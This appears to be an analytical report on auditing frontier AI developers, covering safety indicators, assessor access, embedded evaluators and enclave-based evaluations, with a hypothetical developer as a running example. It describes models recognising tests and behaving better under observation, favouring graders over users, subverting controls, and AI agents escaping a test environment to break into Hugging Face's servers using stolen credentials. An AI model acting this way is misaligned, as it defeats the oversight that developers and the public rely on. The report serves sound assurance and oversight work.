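In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compared how quickly different kinds of assurance lose their value. They rated tests of the model itself as the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. They expected assurance about logging and access controls to last longer, and assurance about committees and lines of responsibility to last longest. These ratings are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and a single access setting can change within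 hours. But if they are roughly right, evidence about the model's abilities most needs renewing, and conclusions drawn from it also depend most on judgment.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a mix of methods. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as configurations. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes more slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

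### Eight specimen indicators

The safety indicators below are this reference's own illustrations, with invented pass marks. No developer or regulator has adopted them.

| Safety indicator | Data source | Pass rule | Cycle | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed models and safeguards match the evaluated ones | Production servers; register of evaluated configurations | Every server matches an entry in the register | Hourly and after each change | A poor evaluation |
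| The misuse classifier screens requests | Model servers' count of responses; classifier's log | At least 99.9% on every route | Daily | Dangerous requests that the classifier scores as harmless |
| The misuse classifier blocks dangerous requests | Test requests sent through every route | At least 95% blocked on each route | Daily | Methods of attack missing from the test set |
| Only approved people read the weights | Storage log; approval system | No read without two current approvals | Daily | Copies in unlisted storage; careless approvers |
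| Training runs cannot reach the internet | Test connections from inside each run | Every connection fails | Hourly | Indirect routes through permitted internal services |
| The monitoring system covers runs that use tools | Job scheduler; monitoring system's list | Every such run is on both lists | Hourly | Runs wrongly labelled as having no tools |
| Required evaluations finish before release | Evaluation register; time of first customer request | Every evaluation finished earlier | Each release | Weak evaluations; internal use before release |
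| A named person accepted the remaining risk | Signed decision record | Complete, and signed before release | Each release, then every six months | A bad decision |

Most of these indicators compare records from two separate systems. The share of requests screened, for example, would always be 100 per cent if it were calculated from the classifier's log alone, because that log records only the requests the classifier screened.

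The indicators would vary greatly in cost, partly because some developers would first have to pay for the safeguard being checked. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Comparing two lists of training runs to see whether the monitoring is on would use very little by comparison, so a developer that already has the monitoring could add that indicator cheaply.

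### A safeguard that changes on day 12

A hypothetical developer called Northmere releases a model on 1 October. Before release, it tests the model together with a classifier that gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. In the tests, the classifier blocks 97 per cent of dangerous requests.

Northmere then calculates a fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, of each part of the tested system: the weights, the model's standing instructions, the classifier and its settings. A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. Northmere stores the fingerprints in a register with the test results, and a program compares every production server with the register each hour.

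Twelve days later, chemistry students complain that the classifier keeps blocking their homework. An engineer raises the blocking score to 0.7 and tries the new setting on 5 per cent of the servers. The next hourly check fails:

```json
{
  "date": "2026-10-13",
  "indicator": "model-match",
  "servers_checked": 4200,
  "servers_matching": 3990,
  "changed_setting": "classifier_block_score",
  "evaluated_value": 0.5,
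  "observed_value": 0.7,
  "result": "fail"
}
```

The failure shows only that nobody has tested the new setting, not that the setting is dangerous. Northmere can restore the old setting or repeat the tests with the new one. If the classifier now blocks only 88 per cent of dangerous requests in those tests, the share that gets through has risen from 3 per cent to 12 per cent. The complaints may still justify some change, but Northmere can now weigh them against that increase.

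Without the indicator, the change might have gone unexamined for months. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of about 110 days between major model releases. If Northmere reviewed its safeguards only at each release, the new setting would have gone unreviewed for another 98 days. Anthropic's policy requires the company to keep its practices in line with its latest risk report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Those reports appear every three to six months, so readers might wait about that long to learn of a change. An hourly comparison could at least give the company a complete list of deviations from which to choose the noteworthy ones.

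This check would raise many false alarms because developers change their systems constantly. If Northmere makes five changes a week and one in fifty weakens a safeguard, the check will fail 260 times a year, but only about five of those failures will involve a weakened safeguard. Northmere could reduce the number of false alarms by registering a range of settings. For example, the program could accept any blocking score of 0.5 or lower, because a lower score blocks more requests.

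Nobody knows how to set a similar range for the weights themselves, since a little extra training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not expect. Northmere would have to treat any new weights as a new model and run at least a short set of tests. The check also assumes that each server accurately reports the model it is running, and proving this may require special hardware.

### When 99.97 per cent leaves 600,000 requests

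Suppose Northmere receives 2 billion requests a day and the classifier screens 99.97 per cent of them. The other 600,000 go unscreened. Whether that is a serious problem depends mainly on how they escape the classifier.

Requests might escape screening at random. When the servers are busy, the classifier sometimes takes too long and the software lets the request through, which engineers call "failing open". Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, so that Northmere receives 2,000 dangerous requests a day. On average, fewer than one dangerous request would be among the 600,000 unscreened. Even if the classifier blocked 97 per cent of the dangerous requests it screened, it would miss about 60. Northmere would gain far more from improving the classifier than from screening the last 0.03 per cent of requests.

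Northmere could also make the software "fail closed", so that it refuses any request the classifier has not screened. That would bring the share to 100 per cent, but hundreds of thousands of requests a day would fail for no reason users could see.

But all 600,000 requests might come through a single route that an engineer forgot to connect to the classifier. The overall share would still be 99.97 per cent, even though the share on that route would be zero. An attacker who discovered the route could send every dangerous request through it. The specimen indicator therefore requires 99.9 per cent on every route rather than overall, which would allow the random failures but not the forgotten route.

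Northmere must also decide how to count deliberate exemptions. Anthropic's policy lets trusted users bypass some of its classifiers, which is reasonable because a vaccine researcher may need answers that the company would refuse to give a stranger. If Northmere left such users out of the count without saying so, it could raise its percentage by exempting more users. It should publish the number of exempt requests separately, as Larkfield does with its excluded accounts.

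### The lack of agreed safety thresholds

Cloud security has a common catalogue of controls in NIST's SP 800-53, but AI safety has no equivalent that developers, auditors and governments all accept. Anthropic found that its earlier practice of defining safety levels with specific lists of controls was "overly rigid" for future models. It now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the risk is low. It also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often.

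Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but a flexible standard is also easier for a company to meet. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

Developers define the same danger differently. OpenAI's middle level for biological and chemical risk applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent applies to a model that can "significantly" help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophe. A model could reach one level and not the other, and neither definition includes a number that a program could check.

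Missing pass marks cannot be the whole explanation, because FedRAMP also lets providers set most of their own. But security engineers largely agree on what to count. They may argue about whether 95 or 100 per cent of staff should use security keys, but they agree that more is better, and they can point to a long history of breaches at companies that relied on passwords. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks to show which test scores predict real harm.

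A numerical threshold is not necessarily easy to check, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, for reasons that probably include AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, which makes ninefold progress in total. Doubling the speed would mean two years of progress in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). But to apply the rule, someone has to estimate the total rate of progress and how much of it came from AI. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, partly to specify that steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI. An indicator based on the March definition could therefore give a different answer from one based on the August definition, even with the same facts.

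Test scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to get a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on 10 per cent of its attempts. If the tester gives it ten independent attempts and counts the best one, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the limit were 20 per cent, the model would pass with one attempt per task but fail with ten. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

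OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score is good evidence of a dangerous ability, but a low score may only mean that the tester gave up too soon, so these results are of limited use for an indicator meant to show that a model is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

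### Recording who decided, and on what evidence

An indicator can still show that someone made a judgment, who made it and what evidence they had. Northmere's decision record could name the officer who accepted the remaining risk, give the time of the decision, and include any written objections from staff and cryptographic hashes of the evaluation reports. A program could then check that the officer signed before the release and that nobody has changed the reports since.

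This check would expose some failures, such as a release that went ahead before anyone had approved it, and would make it harder for a company to write its reasons afterwards. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance currently covers whether developers comply with their safety frameworks, so even a modest check would add something. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. An indicator could supply much of the evidence for that review and report a missed step within a day.

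The record is more useful if it also lists the conditions the decision depends on. OpenAI already promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

Northmere's officer might approve the October release on three conditions:

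- the classifier's blocking score stays at 0.5 or lower;
- the classifier screens at least 99.9 per cent of requests on every route;
- no published method of evading the classifier works for more than 48 hours.

A program could check the first two conditions with the indicators already described. When an engineer raised the blocking score on day 12, the program would mark the approval as lapsed, and the officer would have to renew it or have the change reversed. People would have to check the third condition by searching for new methods and trying them, but the record would at least make clear that this work is needed.

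OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests how this could work in practice. On 7 August, the company judged that the model might have critical hacking abilities and began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools. A program could not have made that judgment, but once the requirement was in place, a program could have checked every hour whether any unmonitored copy of Astra was using tools.

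A record can be complete even if the decision it documents was bad. Northmere's officer could sign a 200-page risk report four minutes after opening it and still pass every check. FedRAMP's indicator on executive support has the same weakness.

An expert therefore still has to read the argument and be free to disagree with it. Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers read a nearly unredacted risk report and publish their criticisms. But the company must hold such a review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one. For other models, an outsider with access to the decision record could confirm that the officer cited a particular evaluation, but would need the evaluation itself to judge whether it supported the decision.

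## What assessors can establish without access to model internals

Suppose Northmere's indicators show that a test for biological weapons knowledge finished two days before release and that the model passed. An outside assessor might still ask whether the test was hard enough, whether the model performed at its full ability, and whether Northmere quietly dropped an earlier test that the model had failed. Whether the assessor can answer these questions depends on what Northmere lets them see.

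### Six kinds of access

The table lists kinds of access roughly from least to most intrusive. The last two rows cover model internals, meaning the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a request), and the data and process used to train the model.

| Access | A claim it can settle | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | The developer published a system card before release | The system card leaves out no bad results |
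| Queries to the product | The product answers a particular dangerous request | The product refuses all such requests |
| Queries with safeguards removed | The model itself can complete a dangerous task | A model that failed the task lacks the ability |
| Internal documents and staff | The safety team recommended delaying the release | The safety team understood the model correctly |
| Weights and activations | A little extra training removes the model's refusals | The model has no hidden tendency to deceive |
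| Training records | The training data included certain virology papers | The model will behave well in situations unlike its training |

Most claims in the last column are that something is absent. Assessors can disprove the claim that a product can't give bad answers by finding a single bad one, but they can't prove it with any number of good answers.

In January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. These sources rarely give the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to tell whether a developer softened or withheld bad results.

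Queries to the product give better evidence, and an assessor can calculate how strong that evidence is. If the product answers a dangerous request with probability p, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. An assessor who sends 30,000 dangerous requests without a failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Northmere receives 2,000 dangerous requests a day, so that rate would still allow one dangerous answer every five days. An attacker who keeps adjusting a request until it works will succeed more often than the average rate.

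The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which Apollo, a safety research organisation, showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it does not recognise as tests. In 1,000 tests, the assessor has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model could not recognise tests, the assessor would expect about ten cases.

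Reading a model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers, may reveal that the model suspected a test, provided that it wrote the suspicion down. Customers usually see a summary of this working at most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

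Documents are better for finding out what a developer knew. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines a report in which Anthropic argued that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. An assessor with both can check whether the redactions mislead the public, even if it is not free to reveal the redacted material.

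*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) is the best-known argument for giving assessors more than black-box access, which lets them only send requests and read the answers. With the weights, an assessor can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to defeat a refusal, instead of guessing. The assessor can also train the model briefly on a dangerous task to see whether an ability appears that the model did not show when asked. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation, code and training data, partly to help them decide where to look.

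Later work supports them in part. Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for. An assessor can see such a trend only by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training, which customers never get. But assessors have found serious faults in the software around a model, where access to the weights probably matters less. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a similar result.

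### One report in two versions

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The figure matters because doubling the speed of progress is one way to reach the company's threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

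METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anyone who read only the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

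A program checking whether the speed-up was below 2 would have passed the estimate of 1.97. Suppose that estimate could be wrong in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure). The chance that the true value was above 2 would then be 44 per cent. If Anthropic was right that its estimates ran high, the chance would be lower, but still far too large for a plain "pass".

METR also did its own assessment of the speed-up, with extensive access to non-public data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had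 made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That right is valuable because it lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Even with access, METR could not settle everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

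### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of one system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company, including its internal use of models, security and decision-making.

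AAL-1 matches best practice in AI when the proposal came out in January 2026, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies and requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of company-level risk. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

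The proposal describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and calls for research and early pilots. AAL-4 is difficult because, to rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that it had seen every relevant training run and that the model it tested was the one customers use. Cryptographic methods may eventually help with the second requirement. METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than most earlier assessments were, but METR works on Anthropic's equipment, so it still depends on the company for much of what it sees.

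Under the proposal, findings lapse when their assumptions fail ("Living assessments, not stale PDFs"), because a conclusion that was right when the auditor reached it may mislead people within days or weeks.

For example, suppose an assessor spends six weeks examining Northmere's test for deception and concludes that it would probably catch a model that lies about having finished a task. The finding holds as long as Northmere keeps the same test questions and the same grading model, the AI that marks the answers. In the ninth week, Northmere switches to a cheaper grading model. A program that compares cryptographic fingerprints detects the change within an hour and marks the finding as lapsed, because nobody has checked whether the new grader is as good as the old one.

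A third condition might be that the tested model can't tell the test from real work. No fingerprint would show when that stopped being true, so the assessor would have to come back to check.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to employees. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

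Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

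OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors and a separate task for each:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task).
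- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess the monitoring again.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor, debug and align its training runs.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both OpenAI and the assessors on the terms, which are more generous in some respects than in others. Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions from different stages of training, and may talk to the engineers responsible. Some of the four assessors will therefore see model internals, but only those their task covers. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run.

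Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

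*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a test was badly designed, since publishing that rarely helps an attacker.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The criticism seems fair, since an employee can follow a suspicion from one team to the next, but an assessor hired to study one training run would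 have to ask first.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some such employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

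The evidence since September resolves only some of this. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic over the early-warning threshold, which an assessor captured by its client probably would not have done. It had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which should help with staffing. But Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at its own discretion. So far, METR has agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, and a harder test would come if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

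A further problem is that the developer may pay its own evaluator. Accenture, a consulting firm, will also provide embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Accenture, much as a cloud provider pays its FedRAMP assessor. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

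Developers have good reasons to limit some kinds of access. Every organisation that holds sensitive material is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor who needs the weights can work with them on the developer's premises, which is safer than taking a copy.

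### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

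The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

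These accounts are partly compatible. A researcher could talk to METR as part of the job and still share something that company policy prohibited. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. An outsider can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the policy said about it.

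Even if OpenAI acted properly, the effect on assessors may be much the same. The researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety at OpenAI. An employee who doesn't know what they're allowed to say has a reason to say less. Assessors often learn from interviews which documents to ask for, so they may miss documents as well as quotations. The rule on attestation protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also means that the company knows which remarks an assessor wants to publish. An indicator could count interviews, but it couldn't show what people left out.

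### What an indicator adds to an expert's question

An indicator can show an outsider that a process ran, when it ran and what result the developer reported. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI illustrate how much this evidence can establish. The middle column of the table below contains this report's suggestions, which neither organisation has adopted.

| Claim that Apollo will assess | What an indicator could report | What an expert still has to judge |
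|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Every change to the reward system had a second reviewer | Whether the rewards encouraged it anyway |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The tests ran on the final model, with 50 attempts per task | Whether the tests were strong and the model took them for real work |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | The monitor covered 99.9% of internal runs and flagged 12 | What the monitor missed |
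| Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning could detect subversion | The monitor caught 95 of 100 planted examples | Whether real subversion would resemble the planted examples |

The last row comes closest to measuring what people care about, because planted examples test the monitor directly. But the developer can plant only the kinds of behaviour it has thought of. Within three weeks, the assessors who attacked the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities that examples based on older attacks would probably have missed. Northmere could add each new attack to its planted set, which would make the daily figure more useful and probably lower it for a while.

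Capability tests have a similar problem. Northmere's biology test might consist of exam questions, which a model can answer from textbooks. The hard part of making a pathogen may be practical, such as noticing that a culture has died and working out why. The public would then learn little about the danger from a score of 31 per cent, however promptly and accurately Northmere reported it. An expert who read twenty of the questions would see this in an afternoon.

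METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An indicator that checked only whether Anthropic had published the report would have passed before Anthropic made those changes.

Hidden tendencies are even harder to assess, because even full access may not show whether a model has them. Suppose a model behaves badly only when it believes its developer has lost control of it. Queries might never create that belief, and the training records might contain no obvious cause of the tendency. Researchers with the weights could look for activations linked to deception, but finding none could mean either that the tendency is absent or that they looked for the wrong pattern. A developer should therefore not report "no hidden tendencies" as an indicator. It could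 report which methods the assessors used, on which version of the model, and when.

### Saving experts' time or keeping them out

The strongest practical argument for indicators is that good assessors are scarce. Apollo's pilot comes to 24 person-months. If assessors spent a quarter of that time finding out which versions of a model existed, which tests ran on each and where the logs were, a reliable register could free six person-months for harder questions.

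The saving may be smaller at first, because someone has to check the register before anyone can rely on it, much as FedRAMP's assessors are supposed to trace a result back to its source. The first assessor might spend as long on that check as on collecting the facts by hand. Later assessors would save more, and so would several working at once, as at OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. A register of tests would make them easier to repeat.

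Indicators also remain in place after an expert review ends. Transluce's review lasts six weeks, and OpenAI may change its tests soon after. Without a record of the change, readers might keep relying on a finding about the old tests.

The worry is that developers would offer indicators in place of access because indicators reveal less about their work. A competitor learns almost nothing from a report that a monitor covered 99.9 per cent of runs, whereas an embedded team sees how the company trains its models. A developer could publish fifty passing indicators and argue that assessors no longer need to see the training records, which would sound better to a busy legislator than a refusal.

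OpenAI narrowed its offer without any such indicators to point to, so developers can restrict access without this excuse, but it would still help them, particularly while the arrangements are voluntary. Under FedRAMP 20x, good daily results don't exempt a provider from the yearly independent assessment. A scheme for AI developers would need a similar rule, under which passing indicators could never reduce an assessor's access, though a failure could increase it. For example, if Northmere's monitor covered less than 99 per cent of runs in any week, the assessor could get that week's raw logs without asking.

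Access could have its own indicator. Every three months, the assessor would publish how many requests for information it had made and how the developer had responded. Northmere, for example, might have received 40 requests, granted 31, narrowed six and refused three. The assessor, not the developer, should publish the count, because Northmere might describe a narrowed request as granted. Apollo's right to disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation is a small step in this direction.

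The count of refusals would be easy to misread, because three refusals to share office plans would matter less than one refusal to share training logs. The count may also omit requests the assessor never made because it expected a refusal. The assessor should add a sentence on what each refusal prevented it from learning, and list the questions it decided not to pursue.

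## Tying the evidence to the model that is actually running

Each hour, Northmere's monitoring program writes a JSON file that lists 4,200 servers as running model M, which the company evaluated before release. An outside assessor who can't examine M's weights or log in to the servers has to rely on Northmere's claim. If 300 servers were running a cheaper model but reported M's fingerprint, the file would be identical. This could happen by accident, for example if a server read the fingerprint from its disk while an older model was still loaded in memory.

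Four tools could help the assessor, but all of them still require some trust.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the assessor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes in a signed log | Files and results that the developer chooses | A dated record that nobody can change unnoticed | The developer's original entry |
| Trusted execution environment | Encrypted weights and encrypted test questions | A score, signed together with hashes of the model and the test | The chip maker, the cloud company and the code inside |
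| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, a question and a lot of computing | An answer, with proof that the committed weights produced it | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| Statistical test from outside | Answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model | The strength of the evidence that the two differ | The trusted copy, and equal treatment of test requests |

### Hashes and signed logs

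A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Before the evaluation, Northmere can give the assessor a 64-character cryptographic hash of M's weights. An assessor who later gets access to the weights can hash the file again and compare the two values. Northmere can't swap in another model without changing the hash, because nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

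Hashing alone does not hide short pieces of data. If Northmere committed to a test score by hashing "31 per cent", anyone could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Northmere would therefore add a long random number to the score before hashing it, and reveal both later.

To record the order of events as well, Northmere can put its commitments in an append-only log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and Northmere signs the newest one. If someone at Northmere alters entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 13. They could recalculate every later entry to hide the change, but the newest hash would then differ from the copy the assessor saved the day before. Outsiders should also compare their copies, because a dishonest developer could keep two logs and show them to different people.

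None of this guarantees that the first entry is true. Northmere could test M and record the results beside the hash of a cheaper model, and the log would preserve the false entry. It could also run a test seven times and record only the best score. Logging the test plan in advance makes that harder, because the assessor can then ask for every result in the plan. But somebody other than Northmere still has to confirm that the model in the log is the one that was tested.

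### An evaluation with secrets on both sides

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can provide that confirmation. It is a sealed-off part of a computer in which the chip encrypts the memory, so even the company operating the machine can't read the data or alter the program. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

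Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used these features to design an audit in which neither side has to show the other its secrets. For Northmere and an assessor with 500 secret questions, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Someone starts an enclave with public code that both sides have inspected.
2. The chip hashes the software and signs the result. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect.
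3. Northmere sends M's weights, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The assessor sends the questions and the grading code in the same way.
4. The enclave runs the model on the questions and releases one overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, questions and grading code. The statement goes into a public log.

The assessor gets a score tied to a particular set of weights without having seen them. Northmere never sees the questions, so it can't train its next model on them. The design also includes a second enclave for later use, which loads a model for customers only if the model's hash matches that of the audited one. This enclave signs each reply to link it to the model, the prompt and the audit result.

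The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues gave a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, already a fairly small model, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without the enclave. Adding the enclave roughly doubled the cost.

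Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, and most of that penalty has disappeared. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with the protection on and off. On up to eight GPUs, well-configured protection reduced the output of models with as many as 229 billion parameters by about 1 to 3 per cent. The loss was 10 to 13 per cent for training, and 30 to 40 per cent when the software was badly configured. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only the protection's effect on performance, not whether it resists attack. None of their tests used more than one machine, whereas the largest models need several.

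In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first such test of one organisation's proprietary frontier-class model on another's secret questions. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, supplied encrypted questions from a part of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with private questions about harmful content. A 2024 trial had used only GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, and a five-row sample of a dataset.

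The pilot protected better against accidental leaks than against dishonesty by Google, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestations. In principle, a developer can keep parts of its code secret if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's code to meet that condition was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or at OpenMined, which makes the software, disclose these limitations. They found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing costs.

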